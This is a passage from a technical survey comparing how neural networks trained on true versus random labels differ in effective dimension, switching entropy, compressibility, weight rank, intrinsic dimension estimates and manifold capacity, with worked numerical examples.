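| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 |

For the shares 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.250 + 3 × 0.230 = 0.940, and exp(0.940) = 2.56. The result is below 4 because the layer uses three of the four directions only weakly.

The second row also describes the two-pixel patches of the previous section, whose variances were 9 for brightness and 1 for the edge. A first layer that whitens these patches gives both directions the same variance, which raises the effective dimension from 1.38 to 2 without adding information or using the labels. Effective dimension changes under this kind of rescaling, whereas canonical correlation analysis ignores it.

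Effective dimension measures spread along straight directions. Points spread evenly around a circle therefore have an effective dimension of 2, although their intrinsic dimension is 1 because a single angle locates each point.

*Effective dimension of machine learning models* (2021) uses the term "effective dimension" for a property of a whole model, roughly how many of its parameters are in effective use, which is unrelated to principal components. This quantity also rises with random labels, so two papers can both report that random labels increase the effective dimension while measuring different things. In the 2021 experiment, the share of random labels rose from 20% to 100% in steps of 20 points, with ten random starts at each step, and the average effective dimension rose along with the test error.

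### One patch at a time

Janik and Witaszczyk measured both quantities under true and random labels in ResNet-56, which has three stages. Layers output 32 × 32 grids with 16 channels in the first stage, 16 × 16 grids with 32 channels in the second, and 8 × 8 grids with 64 channels in the third. A first-stage layer therefore outputs 16,384 numbers per image. If these were treated as one vector, there would be 2^16,384 possible on/off patterns, and practically every image would have its own. The same filter at two neighbouring positions would also count as two units, although it uses the same weights at both.

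Janik and Witaszczyk instead treat the layer as a small network with C outputs that processes one patch at a time, so each position in the grid gives one sample of C numbers. A first-stage layer then has 16 units and gives 1,024 samples per image, or about 51 million for 50,000 images.

This makes the measurement feasible but limits what it shows. Neither quantity depends on how the patches are arranged within the image, so they would show little sign of a network recognising a training image by the arrangement of its parts. The values also do not directly show whether a layer keeps images distinct. Telling 50,000 images apart takes log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits per image. In the third stage, which has 64 positions, about a quarter of a bit per position would be enough if the positions varied independently.

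The number of channels also limits both measures, to 16 bits or 16 directions in the first stage and 64 in the third. A jump in either measure from one stage to the next may therefore simply reflect the wider layers. Comparing the same layer under two kinds of labels avoids this problem.

### ResNet-56 under true and random labels

Janik and Witaszczyk trained ResNet-56 five times on each of several image datasets. Three of the five runs with random labels fit those labels.

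Random labels raised the effective dimension, mostly in the third stage, as one would expect if the early layers depend only on the images and the deeper layers memorise the labels. The deeper layers have to separate two similar images of ships only when random labels put them in different classes.

In the random-label networks, the switching entropy was fairly high throughout, including in the early stages, where the effective dimension had changed little. By this measure, the early layers do appear to be affected by the labels.

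Both results can be right. Effective dimension weights each direction by its variance, so changes in low-variance directions hardly affect it, while switching entropy counts a unit that barely crosses its threshold as much as one with large outputs. Biases also move the thresholds without altering the filters. The energy profile of Chowers and Weiss, which was nearly the same under both kinds of labels, describes only the filters, so first layers with identical energy profiles could still differ in switching entropy.

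But the comparison has two confounds. One is that Janik and Witaszczyk trained the random-label networks without weight decay, so the labels were not the only difference. Their choice is understandable, since weight decay had kept AlexNet from fitting random labels in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with four strengths of weight decay, from none to 0.1. The stronger the weight decay, the more the weight matrices concentrated on a few directions. The outputs of such layers will tend to spread over fewer directions too. Leaving out weight decay could therefore raise the effective dimension regardless of the labels.

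The other confound is that Janik and Witaszczyk computed the measures for the random-label networks on training images rather than test images. A memorising network has learned to keep its training images apart, and it may respond quite differently to new ones. Because of this, and because only three runs succeeded, the profiles are suggestive evidence of where random labels make a difference, but weak evidence of how large that difference is.

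### Compressing the activations of a single class

Switching entropy over a whole dataset includes the variety in on/off patterns that any classifier needs to tell classes apart, such as ships from cats. Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, removed this variety by examining one class at a time. They reasoned that from some depth onwards, images of the same class should produce similar patterns, making the layer close to linear for that class. If the images still produce many different patterns deep in the network, the network is handling them more or less individually.

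Unlike Janik and Witaszczyk, they measure this variety with the rectangle cover number. The patterns form a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each sample and a column for each unit. The rectangle cover number is the smallest number of "switches" needed to produce the table. Each switch turns on a fixed group of units, and a sample may use several switches at once. The patterns 1100, 0011 and 1111 need two switches, because the third pattern is the other two combined. If all rows are the same, one switch is enough and the layer is linear.

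Finding this number exactly is very hard, and near-zero activations make it unreliable, so Collins and colleagues used an approximation. They wrote a layer's activations for 50 images of one class as a matrix A, again with one row per position and one column per channel. For a chosen k, they then searched for two matrices without negative entries, U with k columns and V with k rows, whose product UV is as close as possible to A. This product is a sum of k non-negative components. Because these components cannot cancel each other, each must be zero wherever A is zero if UV is to equal A exactly. An exact product therefore needs at least as many components as there are switches. Collins and colleagues replaced A with UV, ran the rest of the network and recorded its accuracy. They repeated this for increasing k and summarized the layer by the area under the resulting accuracy curve. A large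 area means that a few components are enough to keep accuracy high.

The measures of Janik and Witaszczyk describe a layer's output whether or not the rest of the network uses it, whereas compression tests the effect on the network's answer.

The main experiment used 60 networks, each with 11 convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10. The share of randomised labels ranged from none to all, with ten networks at each level. All the networks fitted their training labels perfectly. Up to the sixth convolutional layer, the areas changed similarly from layer to layer in all networks that had at least some true labels. Between the sixth and tenth layers they diverged, and networks with more random labels had smaller areas. In the eleventh layer, just before the classification layer, images of the same class clustered together. Collins and colleagues call these three phases feature extraction, memorisation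 and clustering.

Both claims hold fairly precisely for label noise. Early layers behave alike, deeper layers do not, and the last convolutional layer has a different role from those just before it. In networks with only random labels, however, the curves already differed at the third convolutional layer, and Collins and colleagues concluded that the whole process had shifted towards the input. Perhaps even a minority of true labels is enough for the early layers to develop as usual, and this stops only when no label is predictable. Either way, results from partly noisy data may not carry over to fully random labels. The early difference is also consistent with the high switching entropy that Janik and Witaszczyk found in the early stages.

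The result could have other causes. If each batch consists of images with the same training label, then with random labels it contains airplanes, cats and trucks together, and this mixture will produce more varied patterns in any network. That cannot be the whole explanation, because batches under heavy label noise are also mixed, but the early layers of those networks looked normal. The area for an early layer also depends on all the layers after it. If memorisation makes the later layers fragile, a small error introduced near the input could make the network's output wrong, even if the early layer was no different.

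The compression method also matters. When Collins and colleagues compressed the last three convolutional layers using principal components, which can cancel one another, a small k was enough for good accuracy even in memorising networks. The method therefore distinguished less well between levels of label noise. Effective dimension also relies on principal components, so it may miss differences in early layers that on/off patterns reveal.

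Collins and colleagues also ran the reverse test, removing the main components and keeping the rest. This did the most damage in networks trained on true labels, whereas removing randomly chosen units did the most damage in networks that had memorised. True-label networks evidently rely on a few directions that do not align with individual units.

The measure, compressibility within a class, also tracks overfitting even when all the labels are correct. Across 96 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes, optimisers and strengths of weight decay, the area for the last three convolutional layers had a correlation of −0.82 with the generalisation error, compared with −0.61 for random removal of units. In three further networks, the area peaked during training almost exactly when the test loss was lowest, before overfitting set in.

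### Conceptual capacity

A ReLU network without max pooling computes a linear function for any fixed on/off pattern of its units, but two different patterns may give almost the same function. Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson illustrate this in *Conceptual capacity and effective complexity of neural networks* with small networks trained on 120 points in a plane. A straight line separated the two classes in the first dataset, each class occupied two opposite corners in the second, and the classes formed intertwined spirals in the third. In all three cases, nearly every training point had its own linear function. By a simple count of these functions, the networks would be equally complex, although the functions for the first dataset were all nearly alike.

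Conceptual capacity corrects for this by taking the similarity of the functions into account. The procedure starts from a sample of N training images. For each image a, it replaces the network f by its linear approximation at that image,

f_a(x) = f(a) + ∇f(a) · (x − a),

and uses this approximation to classify all N images. Szymanski and colleagues call the result a concept. The similarity of two concepts is the fraction of the images to which they assign the same class. These fractions form an N × N matrix, whose eigenvalues, divided by their sum, serve as shares λ̂_i. The conceptual capacity is then −Σ λ̂_i log₂ λ̂_i.

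This is the formula for effective dimension with a different logarithm base and no exponential, applied to functions instead of activations. For two concepts that agree on 80% of the images, the matrix has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), its eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, and the shares are 0.9 and 0.1. The conceptual capacity is then 0.47 bits, or 2^0.47 = 1.38 independent concepts. It would be 0 bits if the two concepts agreed on every image and 1 bit if they agreed on none. The capacity is at most log₂ N for any network, and for a ReLU network without max pooling it is also at most the number of units.

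VGG16 and ResNet101 had a higher conceptual capacity after training on random labels in every comparison. The size of the value is harder to interpret. For ResNet101, random labels on MNIST digits led to a higher conceptual capacity than random labels on CIFAR-10 photographs, although the photographs are more complex. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that the network fit the photographs' random labels using accidental patterns in their busy backgrounds, which the clean digits lack. Conceptual capacity is also unreliable for comparing designs, since ResNet101 generally had a lower value than VGG16 but did worse on test images.

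A further experiment shows that memorising some images makes a network's treatment of others more complex. Szymanski and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images together with up to 5,000 randomly labelled ones, then measured conceptual capacity on the 10,000 correctly labelled images only. Conceptual capacity rose with the number of random labels. To check that the larger training set was not the cause, they added correctly labelled images so that every network trained on 15,000 images. The relation remained, though with more scatter for ResNet101.

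High conceptual capacity does not by itself indicate memorisation, since an untrained VGG16 already has a fairly high value. In one run on CIFAR-10, the value dropped as soon as training began, rose while the network was fitting its labels and dipped again around when test error was lowest. Later, the optimiser became unstable and the value fell to zero, probably because the units had stopped switching. Training also changed the values in fully connected networks with different depths but equal parameter counts. Before training, the deeper networks tended to have higher values, but afterwards the value was about the same for networks with three or more layers.

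Conceptual capacity describes the whole network rather than individual layers. A concept is a way of assigning class labels, and the linear approximation maps pixels to final scores, so it combines the contributions of all layers. The increase under random labels could therefore come from the early layers, the deeper ones or both.

### The rank of the weight matrices

The measures above all describe activations or functions, but a network that has memorised its labels stores them in its weights. Yunis applies the same kind of entropy to the weights. Each singular value σ_i of a weight matrix W measures how strongly W maps one input direction to one output direction. With shares s_i = σ_i / Σ_j σ_j, the effective rank is −Σ s_i ln s_i. Yunis divides this by R, the full rank of the matrix, to compare layers.

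Singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their effective rank is 0.94, and the normalised value is 0.94/4 = 0.24. Four equal singular values would give ln 4 / 4 = 0.35, the maximum for R = 4. The maximum falls to 0.065 for R = 64 and 0.012 for R = 512. Wide layers therefore score low whatever they have learned, so the safe comparison is between two versions of the same layer.

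Yunis trained an MLP, a VGG and an LSTM (a network for sequences such as speech) on true and on random labels, with a constant learning rate. In the middle layers, the effective rank was lower with true labels than with random ones. The difference was large in the MLP and smaller in the VGG, the only convolutional network of the three. The LSTM showed a similar difference but never fitted its random labels completely. Yunis explains that images of the same class share structure that a few strong directions in the weights can capture, whereas images given the same random label lack this shared structure. The differences appeared without weight decay, so they do not depend on the confound in the ResNet-56 experiment.

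The alignment between neighbouring layers also differed between true and random labels. Two layers are aligned when the strongest output direction of the first coincides with the strongest input direction of the second, so that a signal along that direction passes strongly through both. Yunis measured alignment by taking the inner products of the matching singular vectors. The middle layers became aligned and stayed aligned with true labels, but with random labels the alignment appeared early in training and then disappeared. In the VGG, the alignment was faint with either kind of label.

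Weight rank and the effective dimension of the output are related but can move in opposite directions. In the two-pixel example, weights that treat brightness and the edge equally have the highest possible effective rank, 0.69, but the effective dimension of the output is only 1.38 because the unequal variances of the patches remain. Whitening the patches requires weighting the edge three times as strongly as the brightness, which lowers the effective rank to 0.56 but raises the effective dimension of the output to its maximum of 2. The higher rank that Yunis found in middle layers and the higher effective dimension that Janik and Witaszczyk found in the third stage therefore do not confirm each other.

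Storing random labels does not require a high rank either. A 512 × 512 matrix of rank 10 has 10 × (512 + 512 − 10) = 10,140 free parameters. At 32 bits each, these could hold about 324,000 bits, nearly twice the 166,000 needed to store random labels for CIFAR-10. So if training on random labels spreads the weights over more than 10 directions, the reason is not a lack of storage capacity. A layer whose rank barely changes could still hold a large part of the labels.

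## Intrinsic dimension across layers, and why its estimates are disputed

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a representation on a possibly curved surface, whereas effective dimension counts straight directions. In networks trained on true labels, estimates of intrinsic dimension typically rise in the early layers and fall in the deeper ones. In networks trained on random labels, the estimates stay high near the output. A theorem published in 2026 shows that the early rise cannot reflect an increase in the true intrinsic dimension, so it is unclear what the estimates measure.

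### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced the TwoNN method. For each data point, the method uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ to the nearest and second-nearest other points, and their ratio μ = r₂/r₁.

Suppose the points lie on a surface of dimension d and their density is constant out to the second neighbour. The ball of radius r₂ around a point then contains one other point, the nearest neighbour, which is equally likely to be anywhere inside. The chance that it lies within r₂/μ of the centre is that smaller ball's share of the volume, (1/μ)^d. The ratio therefore exceeds μ with probability μ^(−d), and its cumulative distribution is

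F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d).

The density has dropped out, so the method works even if the data are dense in some places and sparse in others. Half of all ratios lie below the median, and setting F to one half gives

d = ln 2 / ln(median ratio).

The median ratio is 2 on a line and 1.41 on a flat sheet. A median ratio of 1.10 gives 0.693/0.0953 ≈ 7.3 dimensions, and 1.05 gives 0.693/0.0488 ≈ 14.2. The ratio approaches 1 as the dimension grows because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its edge, so the nearest neighbour is almost as far away as the second.

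Facco and colleagues use the whole distribution instead of the median. They plot −ln(1 − F) against ln μ, which should give a straight line through the origin with slope d. They leave out the largest 10% of the ratios because a few outliers can distort the slope. With 2,500 points, the estimates were 2.01 for a sheet rolled up in three dimensions and 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube with opposite faces joined to remove the edges.

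The estimate also depends on the scale. Facco and colleagues scattered points over a flat sheet and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 points, the distances between neighbours were much larger than the noise, and the estimate was 2. With many more points, neighbours were close enough for the noise to matter, and the estimate rose. Facco and colleagues consider 2 the useful answer because they want to count only the "soft" directions, in which the data vary appreciably, rather than every direction an infinite sample would reveal. For example, a molecule with N atoms would have 3N dimensions in an infinite sample, although forces between the atoms allow it to move freely in only a few ways.

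### The profile under true labels

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019), Ansuini, Laio and colleagues applied TwoNN to 14 networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, eight versions of VGG and five ResNets. They treated a layer's whole output for an image as a single point, unlike Janik and Witaszczyk, who took one patch at a time. In VGG-16, such a point has 802,816 coordinates after the first pooling layer. They sampled the networks after pooling layers, fully connected layers and whole ResNet blocks, so the profile does not show changes within a block. They analysed seven image categories separately, using 500 images from each, and averaged the results.

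In the VGG networks and ResNets, the estimated intrinsic dimension rose to between 100 and 120 at 20% to 40% of the depth, then fell to around ten at the output. The rise was smaller in AlexNet. Layer size does not explain this shape, because the estimate in VGG-16 kept rising after the layers had begun to shrink. The estimate was nearly flat across the layers of an untrained VGG-16, so training raises it in the middle of the network and lowers it at the end.

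For the last hidden layer, Ansuini and colleagues used about 2,000 images from all categories. Their estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet. Networks with lower estimates made fewer errors on test images, with a correlation of 0.94 between the estimate and the top-5 error (the share of images whose correct class is not among the network's five best guesses). But they found almost no correlation (−0.003) between the estimate and accuracy across 50 copies of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, probably because the accuracies hardly differed.

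They also checked whether the representations are curved. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, about 200 principal components accounted for 90% of the variance, but the TwoNN estimate was only about 18. For Gaussian points generated with the same covariance, the estimate was far higher and kept growing as they added more points. The real representations therefore occupy a small, curved part of the space their variance spans.

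### The late increase under random labels

To compare true and shuffled labels, Ansuini and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on MNIST. With true labels, the estimated intrinsic dimension fell towards the output without first rising. With shuffled labels, the network still fitted every training image, but the estimate grew considerably in the second half of the network. At the output it was close to ten, the maximum for a layer with ten units. Ansuini and colleagues suggest that such an increase could reveal, without a test set, that a network was trained on inconsistent labels.

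A single small network is weak evidence, and the two training runs differed in more than their labels. The random-label network trained for 500 passes with momentum (an optimiser setting that carries part of each step over into the next), while the true-label network trained for 200 passes without it.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018) provide broader support in *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of the second-to-last layer's representations during training, with either clean labels or wrong labels on 40% of the images, in a 5-layer network on MNIST and a 12-layer network on CIFAR-10. Their estimator uses the distances r_i from a point to its k nearest neighbours within a batch of 128. The estimate is the inverse of the average of ln(r_max/r_i), where r_max is the largest of these distances. With clean labels, the estimate declined during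 training. With label noise, it declined less and then rose, while test accuracy first rose and then fell. They saw similar trends on two other datasets, one of them with a 44-layer ResNet.

Their explanation is that a mislabelled image has to move away from the images it resembles and towards those that share its wrong label. Its features differ from those of its new neighbours, so it is an outlier among them, and the region around it needs more dimensions to accommodate it. With fully random labels, this would apply to nearly every image.

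The estimated intrinsic dimension can rise late in training even when the network is not fitting noise. When Ansuini and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with true labels, the estimate for the last hidden layer also dropped and then slowly rose, without substantial overfitting. Comparing a run with one trained on true labels is therefore more informative than looking at the rise alone.

### How brightness can produce the early rise

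Ansuini and colleagues tested an explanation for the early rise in ImageNet networks on MNIST networks, which normally lack it. For each digit image, they drew a random number between 0 and 100 and added it to every pixel. The estimated intrinsic dimension of the input fell from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on these images still reached about 98% accuracy, and its estimated dimension rose and then fell across the layers.

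The estimate fell because an image's nearest neighbours were now mainly those of similar brightness, whatever digit they showed. The true dimension cannot have fallen, since the digits varied as much as before and brightness now varied as well. Once the early layers remove most of the brightness differences, the shapes of the digits again determine which images are neighbours, and the estimate rises again.

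Photographs have this property without any manipulation. Brightness varies far more than anything else in their patches, and Chowers and Weiss found that trained first layers partly even this out. Ansuini and colleagues similarly describe the early rise in intrinsic dimension as a sort of whitening. The first layer's energy profile is nearly the same with true and random labels, so we would expect an early rise with both. The random-label experiment could not test this because it used ordinary MNIST, which produces no early rise.

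In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks discard such information. They measured how much the activation of single units in VGG-16 reveals about the brightness and contrast of the part of the image that affects each unit. Information about brightness fell steadily with depth, and training had already removed much of it in the first layer, where the weights of trained filters average close to zero. Information about contrast peaked in the third convolutional layer and then dropped below its level in an untrained network. They also found that estimated dimension rises and then falls across four areas of the rat's visual cortex, while neurons carry less information about brightness and contrast from one area to the next. These results fit the explanation, but only the MNIST experiment changed the supposed cause and observed the effect.

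### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, object to reading any such profile as a count of coordinates. Their argument rests on a property of the layers themselves. A function f is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

for all x and y. It may push two points apart, but never to more than L times their original distance. Convolutions, ReLUs, pooling, the additions in a ResNet and normalisation layers in a trained network all have this property, and so does any stack of them.

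The proof uses the pointwise dimension, which describes how fast the data thin out around a point. Let p(x, r) be the share of the data within distance r of x. The pointwise dimension at x is

d(x) = lim ln p(x, r) / ln r, as r → 0.

If p(x, r) is proportional to r³ for small r, for instance, then d(x) = 3. Now apply a Lipschitz layer. Every point within distance ρ of x ends up within Lρ of f(x), so the ball of radius Lρ around f(x) contains at least the share p(x, ρ). The logarithm of a small radius is negative, so a larger share means a smaller quotient, and the dimension at f(x) is at most

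lim ln p(x, ρ) / (ln ρ + ln L), as ρ → 0.

As ρ shrinks, ln ρ goes to minus infinity while ln L stays fixed, so L does not affect the limit and the bound is d(x). For example, if L = 10 and p(x, r) = r³, a ball of radius r in the output contains at least (r/10)³ = r³/1000 of the data. The factor of 1/1000 does not affect the exponent, which is still at most 3.

The Hausdorff dimension, which describes the whole set of points, obeys the same rule. It is defined by covering the set with many small pieces and adding up their widths, each raised to a power s. The dimension is the value of s above which a suitable covering can make this sum as small as desired. A Lipschitz layer makes each piece at most L times wider and the sum at most L^s times larger, so if the sum could be made arbitrarily small before the layer, it still can be afterwards.

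Therefore, neither dimension can increase from one layer to the next. This holds even if each class lies on its own surface, so mixing classes cannot explain the measured rise. Schulte and Rügamer found the rise in ResNet-34 even within single ImageNet categories.

Ansuini and colleagues had warned that estimates above about 20 are only lower bounds. These could still preserve the shape of the profile if they fell short consistently, but then the estimates would not rise if the true dimension never rose. Schulte and Rügamer tested the shortfall by drawing 5,000 points from balls of known dimension. The shortfall grew steeply with the dimension, both for TwoNN and for the estimator that uses more neighbours.

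In 50 dimensions, a point's nearest neighbour is typically almost as far away as the edge of the whole dataset, so the assumption of constant density around the point fails. This is because a ball with 1/5,000 of the volume of a larger one has (1/5,000)^(1/50) ≈ 0.84 of its radius, compared with 0.014 in two dimensions. At the peak of the ImageNet profiles, the estimates exceeded 100 dimensions but were computed from only 450 points at a time.

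### Stretched data and a profile without a rise

Schulte and Rügamer conclude that estimated profiles do not indicate the underlying dimension at all, which is more than the theorem shows. The theorem rules out a true rise, but the late fall in the estimates could still reflect a true fall. It also concerns dimension at infinitely small distances. Facco and colleagues designed TwoNN to count the directions that matter at the scale of the sample, and that number can rise through a Lipschitz layer.

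Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) had already described, in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, how stretching can distort estimates of intrinsic dimension. If one coordinate of a surface is multiplied by a large factor, an estimator treats the surface as one-dimensional. If a network undoes the stretching, the estimator can detect the other coordinates again.

For example, if 100 points are scattered over a strip 1,000 units long and 1 unit wide, neighbours are about 10 units apart along the strip, so its width hardly affects the distances between them. The median ratio is close to 2, and the estimated dimension is close to 1. A layer that shrinks the length to 1 unit turns the strip into a square, where the median ratio is about 1.41 and the estimate is about 2. The true dimension was 2 throughout, and the layer did not move any two points further apart.

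If stretched directions cause the rise, it should not appear with data that lack them. Cagnetta and colleagues' random hierarchy model, an artificial classification task, provides such data. A class label generates a few high-level features, each of these generates a group of lower-level features, and so on down to the input. At every step, several groups are interchangeable, like synonyms, and the rules linking features to groups are random. A network can solve the task by learning to treat synonyms alike, level by level.

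Cagnetta and colleagues trained a convolutional network on a hierarchical task with three levels. They estimated the dimension d at each layer from the average distance δ between nearest neighbours in a sample of P points. This distance scales as P^(−1/d), so quadrupling the number of points halves δ in two dimensions but reduces it by only 13% in ten. The estimated dimension fell steadily with depth, without an initial rise. They attribute this to the absence of spurious or noisy directions.

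The result supports the explanation, but it comes from a single task and a different estimator, so other differences between its data and photographs could also account for it. The MNIST experiment is better controlled because it used the same network design and the same digits throughout, and intrinsic dimension rose only when brightness varied.

### What the estimates respond to

TwoNN uses only ratios of distances, so Schulte and Rügamer examined how the distances change from layer to layer. Suppose an image's two nearest neighbours are 10 and 11 units away. If their ratio, 1.10, is also the median ratio, the estimated dimension is 7.3. Adding 10 units to both distances gives 20 and 21, which lowers the ratio to 1.05 and raises the estimate to 14.2. Doubling both original distances gives 20 and 22, which leaves the ratio and the estimate unchanged.

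Schulte and Rügamer found that in the early layers of large language models, which have the same number of units in every layer, near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts. This pushes the ratios of their distances towards 1 and raises the estimates. In AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, the distances to the first five neighbours also grew and shrank by similar amounts. These distances closely followed the average length of the representations, measured from the origin, and Schulte and Rügamer consider length a likely driver of the estimates. But length alone cannot be the cause, because doubling the length of every representation doubles all distances and leaves the ratios unchanged. And in the convolutional networks, the lengths mostly decreased with depth, even where the estimates rose.

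Their other candidate is the entropy of the variance shares, which is the logarithm of effective dimension. They compute it on whole-layer outputs, and its profile across layers closely resembles that of the estimated intrinsic dimension in convolutional networks, vision transformers and language models. (For the language models, the estimates also used ratios of distances to farther neighbours, up to the 64th.) They therefore propose treating the estimates as a sign of how widely variance spreads over straight directions.

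That reading fits the early rise, since whitening spreads the variance more evenly, but it cannot be complete. Ansuini and colleagues generated Gaussian points with the same covariance as the real representations, and so the same entropy, yet the TwoNN estimate for the Gaussian points was far higher. They also found that the number of principal components needed for 90% of the variance had a similar profile across layers in trained and untrained VGG-16 networks, while the TwoNN profiles were very different. Nearest-neighbour distances evidently depend on how the points cluster, or on the curvature of the surface they lie on, in ways that the variances do not capture.

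Variation in the lengths of data vectors can also distort the estimates. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, start from an estimator that compares the data with simulated balls of known dimension, using the distances to neighbours and the angles between the directions to those neighbours. For data with a true dimension of 70 and strongly varying vector lengths, the standard version gave an estimate of 22.8. The estimate rose to 66.7 when they stopped penalising differences in the average angle, and to 71.9 when they instead used the standard version and removed the variation in length.

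Huang and colleagues then applied the modified version, TwoNN and a third estimator to four pretrained convolutional networks. With all three, the estimated dimension rose and then fell across the layers. The height of the peak, however, depends heavily on the calibration. Restoring the penalty for the average angle lowered the estimate there by 100 to 214 dimensions.

### Whether the contrast between labels survives

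The theorem compares a layer only with earlier layers in the same network, so it does not contradict the difference between networks trained on true labels and those trained on random labels. It does imply that the growth in estimated dimension in the second half of the random-label MNIST network, like the early rise in VGG, cannot be growth in true dimension.

What remains is a difference in neighbour distances. The table converts some of the estimates back into median ratios, using the formula for d.

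| Data or layer | Estimated dimension | Implied median ratio |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits with random brightness, input | 3 | 1.26 |
| MNIST digits, input | 13 | 1.055 |
| Random-label MNIST network, output | close to 10 | about 1.07 |
| ResNet-152, last hidden layer | 12 | 1.059 |
| AlexNet, last hidden layer | 25 | 1.028 |
| VGG and ResNet, peak | 100 to 120 | 1.0070 to 1.0058 |

At the peak, the second neighbour is less than 1% further away than the first, and going from 100 to 120 dimensions corresponds to a change of about 0.1% in relative distance. The contrast between labels appears in the last layers, where the ratio between the two distances is larger and TwoNN is fairly accurate, so bias in high dimensions is unlikely to have produced it. Ma and colleagues did not rely on the disputed reading either. They noted that their estimate describes how distances grow around a point, which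 depends only partly on the dimension of the surface.

Uneven lengths are a more serious concern, because if random labels make some representations much longer than others, that alone could change the estimates. Rescaling all representations to the same length before measuring neighbour distances would test this.

The contrast is best supported for the last hidden layer under partial label noise, where Ma and colleagues found it on four datasets. The only evidence for fully random labels, and for how the estimate changes from layer to layer, comes from the single MNIST network. There the estimate grew only in the second half of the network, which agrees with the claim that most of the fitting happens in deeper layers. It also agrees with Janik and Witaszczyk's finding that random labels raise the effective dimension mostly in the third stage of ResNet-56. But the MNIST and ResNet-56 results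 are not fully independent, because both measures depend on how widely the variance spreads.

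## How separable true and random classes are at each layer

Manifold capacity measures how easily a linear boundary can separate classes in a representation. The classes can come from true or random labels, so researchers can measure the same activations twice, once with each set of labels. Neighbour distances and variance shares are calculated without class labels, so random labels can affect them only indirectly.

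### The critical ratio of classes to dimensions

In a layer with N units, the representations of all images in a class, such as cats, form a cloud of points in N-dimensional space, called an object manifold. If a coin toss labels each of the dataset's P classes plus or minus, with all images in a class getting the same label, there are 2^P possible divisions. A division is linearly separable if some hyperplane, the flat boundary of a linear classifier, has every plus cloud on one side and every minus cloud on the other.

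When P and N are large, a random division of the classes is almost always separable if the ratio of classes to dimensions, P/N, is below a critical value, and almost never separable if it is above that value (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020, *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*). This critical value is called the manifold capacity, α. Separating 100 classes takes about 2,500 dimensions if α is 0.04, and about 250 if α is 0.4. One way to measure α is to project the representation onto n random directions and find the n at which half of the random divisions are separable, which gives α = P/n. Most studies use a faster formula from statistical physics, which agreed well with direct measurements in AlexNet and VGG-16.

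The critical ratio is highest, at 2, when every class is a single point. For example, four points in a plane can be labelled plus or minus in 2⁴ = 16 ways. A line through the origin crosses each point once as it makes half a turn, so it separates the points in four ways. Either side can be plus, so the line can produce 8 of the labellings, or half of the total. In N dimensions, a hyperplane through the origin can likewise produce half of the labellings of 2N points, which is why the ratio is 2 for single points.

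α is lowest when the M images of a class lie no closer to one another than to other images. Giving them the same sign then doesn't make separation easier. The M × P points behave like separate classes, which are separable as long as M × P is less than 2N, so the lower bound is α = 2/M, or 0.04 with 50 images per class. Because the bound depends on M, values from studies with different numbers of images per class are not directly comparable.

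### Class radius, class dimension and centre correlation

Cohen and colleagues explain manifold capacity by the shape and position of the clouds. A separating hyperplane depends on at most one point from each cloud, its anchor point, which is either one of the images or a weighted average of several. The anchor point depends on where the other classes lie and which signs they have. Over many random divisions, the anchor points of a class scatter around a centre. The class radius R is the size of this scatter relative to the distances between classes, and the class dimension D is the number of directions it covers. R and D describe the anchor points rather than the whole cloud, so D differs from both effective dimension and intrinsic dimension.

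A simple approximation connects the three quantities. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, give it as

α ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D.

It holds for clouds that are not too small, since the manifold capacity α cannot exceed 2. In *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017), capacity changes from high to low at a radius proportional to 1/√D, where D is the cloud's dimension, so higher-dimensional clouds must be smaller to remain easy to separate.

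Cohen and colleagues measured class dimension and radius in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using the 10% of each class's images that scored highest for that class (about 100 images per class). From the early layers to the last hidden layer, the dimension fell from above 80 to about 20, and the radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. The table shows the results of applying the approximation to these values.

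| Class dimension D | Class radius R | Manifold capacity α |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.4 | 0.019 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 0.076 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.128 |

At the pixels (first row), α is about 0.02, the lower bound for 100 images, so the images of a class are hardly easier to separate from the rest than random points would be. The fall in dimension alone brings α to 59% of its final value, close to the 55% that Cohen and colleagues calculated for the last layers.

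Centre correlation is the average absolute cosine between the centres of different classes. If the cat and dog centres lie in nearly the same direction, half of all random divisions of the classes into two groups put cats and dogs in opposite groups, and the separating hyperplane has to pass through the narrow gap between them. High centre correlation therefore lowers manifold capacity. Centre correlation fell with depth in the trained AlexNet but not in an untrained one.

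Cohen and colleagues found that manifold capacity hardly rose with depth in an untrained network. In the trained network, it stayed near the lower bound at every layer when they shuffled the images between classes. Features learned from true labels therefore do not make arbitrary groups of images, such as randomly labelled classes, easier to separate. If such groups become separable at some layer, training must have fitted those particular groups.

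### Training with half the labels permuted

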